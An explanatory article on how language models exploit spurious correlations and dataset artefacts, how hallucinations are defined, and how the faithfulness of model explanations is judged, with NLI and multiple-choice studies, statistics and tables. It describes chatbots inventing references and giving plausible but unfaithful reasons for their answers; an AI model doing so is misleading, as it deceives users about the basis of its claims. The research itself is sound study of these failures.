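# Shortcuts, unsupported statements and the reasons language models give for their answers

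## What counts as a shortcut, an unsupported statement and a justification

A language model is a computer program that generates text. People use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and sort messages into categories. A model can reach a right answer by relying on a pattern that has little to do with the question. It can also give a fluent, specific answer that nothing supports. If the user asks for a reason, the model generates that as text too, so the reason needs checking as much as the answer. Several branches of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for handling human language, study these problems, and they sometimes use the same word in different senses.

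### Language models and a test task

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each word from the words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write this as a product. The probability of a whole passage is the probability of each word given all the earlier ones, multiplied together:

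p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In practice the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, dates this two-stage method to about 2018. Around 2021, prompting came into use alongside this method. In prompting, the user describes a task or shows a few worked examples in the input, and the model's parameters don't change. Chat models are also trained further after pretraining, partly to make them state fewer falsehoods.

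Much of the research on shortcuts uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote a new one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker added in the neutral hypothesis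 that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and wrote in the contradictory one that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

The labels depend on a convention about whether the two sentences in a pair describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to a single photo, which let them assume in most cases that both sentences described the same thing.

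### Spurious correlation and reliance

A feature is any property of an input that a program can detect, such as the presence of the word "not" or the length of a sentence. It correlates with a label when the label is more or less common among inputs with the feature than among all inputs, that is, when p(y | x) ≠ p(y) for label y and feature x. In SNLI, the base rate p(y) is about one third for each label, because every worker had to write one hypothesis for each label. If half of the hypotheses containing a given word were contradictions, that word would correlate with contradiction.

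To be spurious, a correlation must also not be part of the task. Counting cannot establish this second condition, and researchers disagree about how to apply it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label on its own. On their view, p(y | x) should be uniform over the labels for every simple feature, and any departure is spurious. In their example, "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not decide on that word alone. They do allow exceptions. One task they examine is deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. After "have", a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, as in "have a box of pens". They do not count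 this as an artefact, because the grammar almost completely determines the answer.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the strict definition on a toy grammar joined to a causal model. He found that some features correlate with the label even though changing them would not change it, while others would change the label but show no correlation with it. Since almost every word correlates with some label in a real collection of text, Eisenstein concludes that someone with knowledge of the domain has to pick out the harmful correlations. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on many of the suspect features. For example, the sentence about the bamboo seller no longer contradicts the caption if "not" is removed. However, going straight from "not" to "contradiction" without reading the premise is not part of the task.

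An artefact is a spurious correlation that comes from the way people collected or wrote a dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) points out that the fault lies in the mix of examples and does not make any single example incorrect.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the birthplace of a private individual named Velkov, whom no document in the model's training data mentions. The model answers that Velkov was born in Russia. People with surnames ending in "-kov" are more likely than people in general to have been born in Russia. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted this kind of link in artificial biographies to study confident errors. But many Bulgarians have such surnames too, and changing Velkov's surname would not change where Velkov was born.

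Whether the guess is a fault depends on the task. Name endings are fair evidence for estimating how many people on a long list come from Russia. For a question about one person, they support "probably" at most, and the model left that word out. Gardner and colleagues make a similar allowance for the word "amazing", which is useful to a program that only has to sort reviews but misleading in a test of whether the program understands them.

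A model relies on a feature when its output causally depends on that feature, and showing this requires an intervention. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, calls one such procedure an invariance test. The analyst changes a property that should be causally irrelevant to the label and checks whether the prediction changes. To test whether a model infers birthplaces from surname endings, the analyst could invent a few hundred people, ask for each one's birthplace, and then make a counterfactual edit, a small change to the input, by swapping only the surname. No record exists under either name, so if the answers follow the endings, the model relies on the endings. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a spurious correlation. Demonstrating one requires evidence about both the data and the model, because a model may ignore a correlation that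 is present in the data.

### Unsupported statements

An unsupported statement is usually called a "hallucination", but definitions differ on whether it has to be false. Kalai and colleagues use the term for confident, plausible falsehoods. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, apply it to any part of a summary that the input document doesn't support, even if that part is true. They exempt paraphrases and sound inferences. The broad sense covers any plausible statement that is supported by neither the given source nor what the model has learned.

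A model can depart from a source by contradicting it, which is called "intrinsic" hallucination, or by adding to it, which is called "extrinsic" hallucination. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives an example of each. If a document mentions an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contradicts the document, while a summary that includes a flood the document never mentions adds to it. Some researchers use the terms differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for statements that contradict the training data or reality, so a true addition would not count as a hallucination.

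Summaries sometimes add true information that is not in the article. One article that Maynez and colleagues used reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but does not give the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added "2016", as did the journalist's. The date was probably in the model's training data, in which case what the model learned supports the addition even though the article does not. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when background knowledge confirms them, but they report that the field has no consensus on this. In their study, three annotators judged each summary of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the additions they found were erroneous.

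A lucky guess is a purer case of a statement that is true but unsupported. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had happened to be right, it would have been as unsupported as the other two. A statement can also be false but supported, as when a model copies a misprint from a document. Every false statement would be unsupported only if everything the model learned or received were correct, and even then some unsupported statements would be true.

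Many studies nevertheless count only false statements, since a researcher can compare those with an answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of abstention (declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know"), notes, however, that an answer may fail to match the key simply because the key omits a valid wording.

### Two meanings of "why?"

The user now asks the chatbot why it gave Russia as Velkov's birthplace, and the chatbot cites a biography that does not exist, giving a title and a publisher. Invented references are a familiar kind of unsupported statement. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, and all three were wrong.

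The user could have been asking for a justification, which is evidence that the answer is true (such as an entry in a civil register), or for an explanation, which is an account of what produced the answer. Lyu uses "explanation" in this causal sense, to mean an account of which input features, model structures or decision rules led to a prediction. An explanation may be a rationale, which is a part of the input offered as the reason, or a self-explanation, which the model writes about its own output.

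In the Velkov example, what explains the model's answer is different from what justifies it. "Because the surname ends in -kov" would correctly explain the answer but only weakly justify it. A register entry found the next day would justify the answer, but it wouldn't explain why the model gave it, because the entry played no part in producing the answer. The invented biography neither explains nor justifies the answer, though it appears to do both.

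### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. For example, training a model on explanations that people wrote tends to make its own explanations more plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive reason that had no part in the forecast.

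Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Raters who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works. Human answer keys are no better as a standard, because they reflect people's views of what the model should have done, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one.

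They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and will therefore misdescribe some of it. They propose instead to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs.

The word "faithful" can cause confusion because it has another meaning in research on summarisation and translation, where a faithful text is one that keeps to its source. Lyu observes that the source is available for comparison in those fields, whereas an explanation has to be compared with the model's actual reasoning, which is usually unknown. A summary can keep strictly to its article without showing anything about how the model chose what to include.

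### Right and wrong answers, good and bad bases

An answer has a good basis when what produced it (its explanation) is also sound evidence for it (its justification). An answer can be correct or incorrect whether or not it has a good basis, which gives four combinations.

| | Good basis | Bad basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model reads a register entry that gives Omsk as Velkov's birthplace, and the entry is correct. | The model goes by the surname, and Velkov happens to come from Omsk. |
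| **Wrong answer** | The model reads the same entry, but a clerk made a mistake and Velkov comes from Plovdiv in Bulgaria. | The model goes by the surname, and Velkov comes from Plovdiv. |

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, distinguishes the rows but not the columns. If nine out of ten people with "-kov" surnames in a test set come from Russia, a model that goes by the surname scores 90% on them, and so does a model that consults a register with one wrong entry in ten. On a set of people from Sofia, the first model will get nearly everyone wrong, while the second will do about as well as before. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a similar case in banking, where a model rightly recommends refusing a mortgage but cites a ratio limit of 0.7 when the guidelines set it at 0.6. If the model really applied the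 0.7 limit, an applicant with a ratio of 0.65 will get a loan that the guidelines forbid.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. The surname guesser would be perfectly calibrated on the first test set if it answered "Russia" with 90% confidence every time, even though it would have no information about Velkov beyond the surname.

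AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that an error detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector that used the surname guesser's confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, because that confidence is 90% for every answer, right or wrong.

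## Finding artefacts in a dataset

Artefacts are patterns across many examples, so finding them requires statistics rather than reading the dataset one example at a time.

### Classifiers that receive only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained and tested on incomplete inputs. For NLI, the analyst deletes every premise, trains a new model on the hypotheses and their labels, and measures its accuracy on test hypotheses. The analyst then compares this accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so a score well above the majority baseline means that something in the hypotheses correlates with the labels.

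In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, who coined the term "annotation artifacts", tested whether a classifier could label hypotheses without their premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources, fastText scored 53.9% on the kinds of text that appear in the training data and 52.3% on other kinds. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on each.

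One explanation is that crowd workers fell into habits that let them write quickly. To write an entailed sentence, a worker could replace "dog" with "animal" or a beach with "outdoors", or drop an exact number. To write a neutral one, they could add a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost anything people do in photographs. "Cat" is another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length is also informative, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" for entailment, and had puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

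In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural classifier on only the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
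| SPR | Programs converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Programs converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |

On the other four datasets, the classifier did no better than always giving the most common label. Relative to the majority baseline, its largest gains were on the two datasets for which workers wrote sentences to order, which fits the explanation based on workers' habits. But datasets built in other ways can also contain clues. On SPR, the hypothesis-only score was higher than 80.6%, the best published result for a system that used both sentences.

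Some of this may not come from artefacts. One SPR hypothesis reads "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and a person could guess the label from knowing what judges do. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge this way may be a legitimate part of understanding language, although it isn't inference from a premise. A high score also doesn't show what a model does when it has both sentences. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) treats a high score as a warning that a model given both sentences might be ignoring the premise.

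A low score is weaker evidence than it looks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, rigged a version of SNLI to show why. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the two together give away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
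| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels. If the sentences contain only code words, a classifier given just the premise or just the hypothesis can do no better than chance, but a classifier given both can label every pair correctly without understanding the sentences.

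Feng and colleagues then looked for clues of this kind in the real SNLI. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. One of those errors was on the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", paired with a premise about a boy smiling at a camera. Given the word "camera", the model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, apparently because the training data contained several examples in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. Even if "camera" is slight evidence of a smile, relying on that word is very different from reading the premise, and a hypothesis-only test cannot detect it.

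### Testing single features against the labels

A partial-input score shows that clues exist but doesn't identify them. The analyst can find them by counting how often each word or phrase occurs with each label. For example, *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier that used only such short patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText's 67.2%, so a list of telltale phrases captures most of what a hypothesis-only classifier can exploit.

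The strength of a link is often expressed as an odds ratio. Suppose that a dataset contains these invented counts:

| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| **With "never"** | 100 | 70 |
| **Without "never"** | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Among examples with "never", the odds of contradiction are 100 to 70, or 1.43. Among the rest they are 10,000 to 20,000, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 1.43 / 0.5 = 2.86, where 1 would mean no link. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report the same figure for "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI in their paper on *UNMASK*, a system that finds and checks shortcuts automatically. Liu and colleagues, however, found that 79.0% of MultiNLI hypotheses with "never" were contradictions, which implies an odds ratio of roughly 7.5. The two teams must have counted differently, perhaps by searching different sentences or different samples of the data.

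A ratio also has to be larger than chance would produce. A phrase that occurs once has a perfect correlation with whatever label it happened to get. Gardner and colleagues deal with this by computing a z-statistic for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of one label among the n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected if there were no link, which is one third in SNLI. For "never" in the table, p̂ is 100/170 and z is about 7. With 10 contradictions in 17 occurrences, the share would be the same, but z would be only 2.2. A very common word can reach a high z on a slight imbalance. If a word occurs 100,000 times and 34.5% of those examples have one label, z is nearly 8. This is why "for" and "to" showed the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label in SNLI, although nobody would notice them by eye.

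SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and with three labels that makes 84,000 possible tests. At a significance level of 1%, about 840 of them would be positive even if no word were linked to any label. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28,000 words, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2.8 million tries (a z of about 5). This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses real links that are weak.

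The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ravuru and Srivastava use, is more lenient. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the accepted findings. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × α, and accepts the findings up to that rank. With α at 5%, about one in twenty accepted findings may be false.

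Ravuru and Srivastava then repeat the test on examples they had set aside. This matters because choosing the strongest links out of thousands favours those exaggerated by chance, and the same exaggeration seldom recurs in fresh examples. But the fresh examples come from the same workers following the same instructions, so a link that replicates is a real property of the dataset and may or may not be spurious.

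### The dispute over single words

On the principle that no single word should predict a label, Gardner and colleagues count nearly every word that passes their test as an artefact. They explain the imbalances with a simple model of how people write examples. Suppose that "amazing" would occur equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, but that writers discard a share r of the unfavourable ones because the word feels out of place. For every favourable example, 1 − r unfavourable ones remain, so the favourable share is

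p(favourable | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard one in five, the share is 1/1.8, or 56%, instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% but makes the imbalance easier to detect, which is why Gardner and colleagues expect larger datasets to show more artefacts.

Eisenstein replies that ordinary language would fail this test even without any such bias. His toy reviews have three parts: a dish, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a favourable label. Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 70% of pizza reviews are favourable. Reviewers in another town might prefer sushi, and a model that relied on the dish would fail there. Changing "pizza" to "movie" would usually leave the label unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes the review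 unfavourable.

The verb phrase and the adjective would both stop predicting the label only if half of the favourable reviews used a negation, such as "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and half of the unfavourable ones did too. Real reviewers do not write like that, and each additional rule of grammar would add similar conditions. Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, the words would still matter, because changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the label.

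Eisenstein concludes that removing artefacts will help most where a feature correlates with the label but changing the feature should not change the label, as with actors' names in a film review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* points out that training a model to ignore negation would be a mistake, because the label depends on negation.

Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want a test that a program cannot pass without combining words, whereas Eisenstein is concerned with predictions that fail when the text comes from a different source. His argument is convincing for the second purpose, and it limits the z-test to the smaller but still useful role of listing candidates for someone to examine. Gardner's criterion is also not sufficient for a good test of understanding. The code words in Feng and colleagues' rigged data satisfy it exactly,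 yet a program can solve that dataset with a table of nine entries.

### Testing on a second dataset

A correlation that comes from how one group collected its data may be missing from another group's data. An analyst can therefore look for artefacts by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task. Haroon (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Mislead* for fake news and sarcasm, using the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa. In Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu news dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones average 35. A model fine-tuned on this dataset classified 92.9% of its held-out articles correctly. On Notri-Fact, another Urdu dataset, in which both classes average 160 to 170 words, the model classified 99.7% of the articles as fake and was right on 50.1%. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind gave 77.3% accuracy.

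Haroon's explanation is that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. The model's predictions fit this explanation, but other results support it less clearly. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training and testing, accuracy fell only to 92.2%, so the model could do nearly as well with most of the length difference gone. Testing that model on Notri-Fact would have checked the explanation more directly, but the study does not include this test. In the sarcasm experiments, a model trained on forum posts, where sarcastic posts are shorter than the others (42 words against 56), still reached 64.0% on tweets, not far below the 68.5% of a model trained on tweets. Results from the two English news datasets suggest a different cue. In ISOT, one of the two, every real article comes from Reuters. Models trained on ISOT scored 100% on ISOT articles and about 50%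 on the other dataset, so they may have learned to recognise a publisher. The drop in accuracy shows that something the models learned did not carry over, but it does not identify what that was.

A model can also do well on a second dataset because that dataset has the same artefacts as the first. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and measured how well it told the labels apart on SNLI and other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.85 on SNLI and about 0.63 on MultiNLI, where workers had followed similar instructions. It was also about 0.63 on SICK, although people only labelled the pairs in that dataset and were not asked to write hypotheses. On JOCI it was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, so the clues it had learned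 were slightly misleading there. JOCI would therefore be better than SICK for checking a model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI.

### Data written by language models

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of the training premises. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT then scored 96% on the sentences from GPT-4, 91% on those from Llama 2 and 86% on those from Mistral 7B, compared with 72% on the human sentences.

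The artefacts in the models' sentences resemble those in the workers' but are more uniform. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. A classifier trained only on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on human ones. Checking the labels would not have exposed these artefacts, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they examined by hand. The experiment shows that a dataset can have accurate labels and still be easier to solve by shortcut than the human data it replaces. The three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied sentences.

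### Multiple-choice questions answered from the options alone

Developers commonly compare language models on multiple-choice benchmarks, where deleting the question is the equivalent of deleting the premise. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to bring the number of options to ten, where guessing gives 10%. These scores measure how well right answers can be told from wrong ones by their text alone, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on those differences.

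Removing the questions that a model can answer this way works poorly. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the HellaSwag benchmark, was made partly to reduce such clues, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 93% on it, against 87% on the original. Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen a related problem in NLI, where removing every contradiction that contains "no" creates a new artefact because the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral examples.

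*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested filtering as a repair on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Without seeing the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct option 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov removed the questions it answered correctly in most of eight random orderings of the options. It scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right without seeing the question.

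Part of any such score may come from a tendency to choose one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the remaining items, and because A was the right answer to 29% of them, it scored 29.2% without using the options' content. To correct for this, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers at each position by the share of right answers there, added the four products, and subtracted the total from the model's score. That left Llama with half a percentage point and GPT-5.6 with 26.5 points.

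Those 26.5 points may come from knowledge of the subject rather than flaws in the writing. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code could spot the genuine phrase without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found signs of something similar in the reasoning that models wrote out when given only the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models often tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they did so on ARC, the reconstruction matched the original in meaning in 83% of successful attempts and 9% of failed ones. Other successes did depend on flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because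 the other three options were kitchen items, and it chose wrongly when the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not show how a model chose. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty questions, builds on the idea of reconstruction by having the model guess the missing question and then checking the guess against the original.

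A model may also have seen the question in training. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, found that the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from their four options, through either memory or skilful inference. Ovcharov tried to separate the two on law exam questions by hiding one wrong option and asking models to supply it, since a model cannot work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure to the test. But when the question was hidden, it answered those items no better than the others, so memory probably explains little of its score.

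## Testing whether a model relies on an artefact

A model may ignore a correlation in its training data, because several features usually predict the same label. The model can learn to rely on any of them, on a mixture, or on what the sentences mean. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, examined MultiNLI pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction are ten times as high for these pairs as for others. This was the strongest of the ten correlations they selected, but the only one they could not confirm in either of the models they tested.

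Ordinary test data usually contains the same correlation as the training data, so testing whether a model relies on a shortcut requires inputs on which following it would change the answer. Researchers write new examples on which the shortcut fails, edit the suspect feature out of existing examples, or recombine features that always appeared together in training.

### Challenge sets

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for NLI. They suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. One HANS example pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it, because the actor paid the doctor.

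HANS also tests for two narrower rules. A model using the first accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so it wrongly infers from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. A model using the second accepts any complete grammatical unit in the premise, so it wrongly infers from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

The MultiNLI training data favours such rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

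HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. Any noun is a plausible subject for any verb in the vocabulary, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84% on the test set, and then ran it on HANS. Guessing would give 50% in every cell of this table.

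| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | BERT's accuracy when entailment holds | BERT's accuracy when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

Lopsided errors are better evidence of a shortcut than a low score, which could also mean that the sentences are hard. HANS is not easy for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the workers did about equally well whether entailment held (75%) or failed (77%), while nearly all of BERT's errors were on pairs where entailment failed. A lack of grammatical knowledge is also unlikely to explain these errors. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although earlier work had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects.

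Passing HANS can be misleading as well. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100%. They then repeated the experiment with some kinds of example left out. When they left out passive premises that entail their hypotheses, BERT scored 0% on them. The training data still contained passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

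A model that tends to deny entailment in general would also score higher on the pairs that BERT got wrong, so both halves of the set are necessary. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports this tendency in GPT-4o, which predicted non-entailment too often on HANS when its prompt included a graph of each sentence's meaning.

BERT's result is dated, and a single run is unreliable even for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava trained three copies of it with different random seeds. On the word-overlap pairs where entailment fails, the copies averaged 10% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 points. RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more pretraining, averaged 81% on those pairs but only 30% and 41% on the corresponding pairs for the two narrower rules.

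### Counterfactual edits

A challenge set compares a model's answers to sentences that may differ in more than the suspect feature. A counterfactual edit gives more direct evidence because it ideally changes only that feature. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates the whole process, including the search for features worth testing.

For MultiNLI, the search starts with 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o receives them in batches of 40, without labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch, each written as a rule that a computer can run. One rule returns "true" if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, including "never", "no" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules against their descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrites those that do not match. In this run, removing duplicates and faulty rules reduced the 625 proposals to 172. UNMASK then applied the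 statistical screening described in the previous section and kept ten of them.

UNMASK then runs a quick check of the model on examples that have the feature but not its usual label, such as neutral pairs with "not" in the hypothesis. A model that relies on negation should label these pairs as contradictions more often than it does pairs without the feature. All ten rules passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, including the one that later failed. The check cannot isolate the effect of "not", because pairs containing the word may differ from other pairs in many ways.

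GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the feature while keeping the relation between the sentences. A program reapplies the rule to confirm that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. In one original hypothesis, temples in Nepal cannot take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". Both versions contradict the premise.

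UNMASK then measures how the edit changes the model's probability for the label linked to the feature:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

If the probability of contradiction falls from 90% to 82%, the shift is −8 percentage points. UNMASK counts a feature as used if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test has a p-value under 1%. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The results for each feature were the same across all three copies of each model.

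| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average shift, BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
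| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
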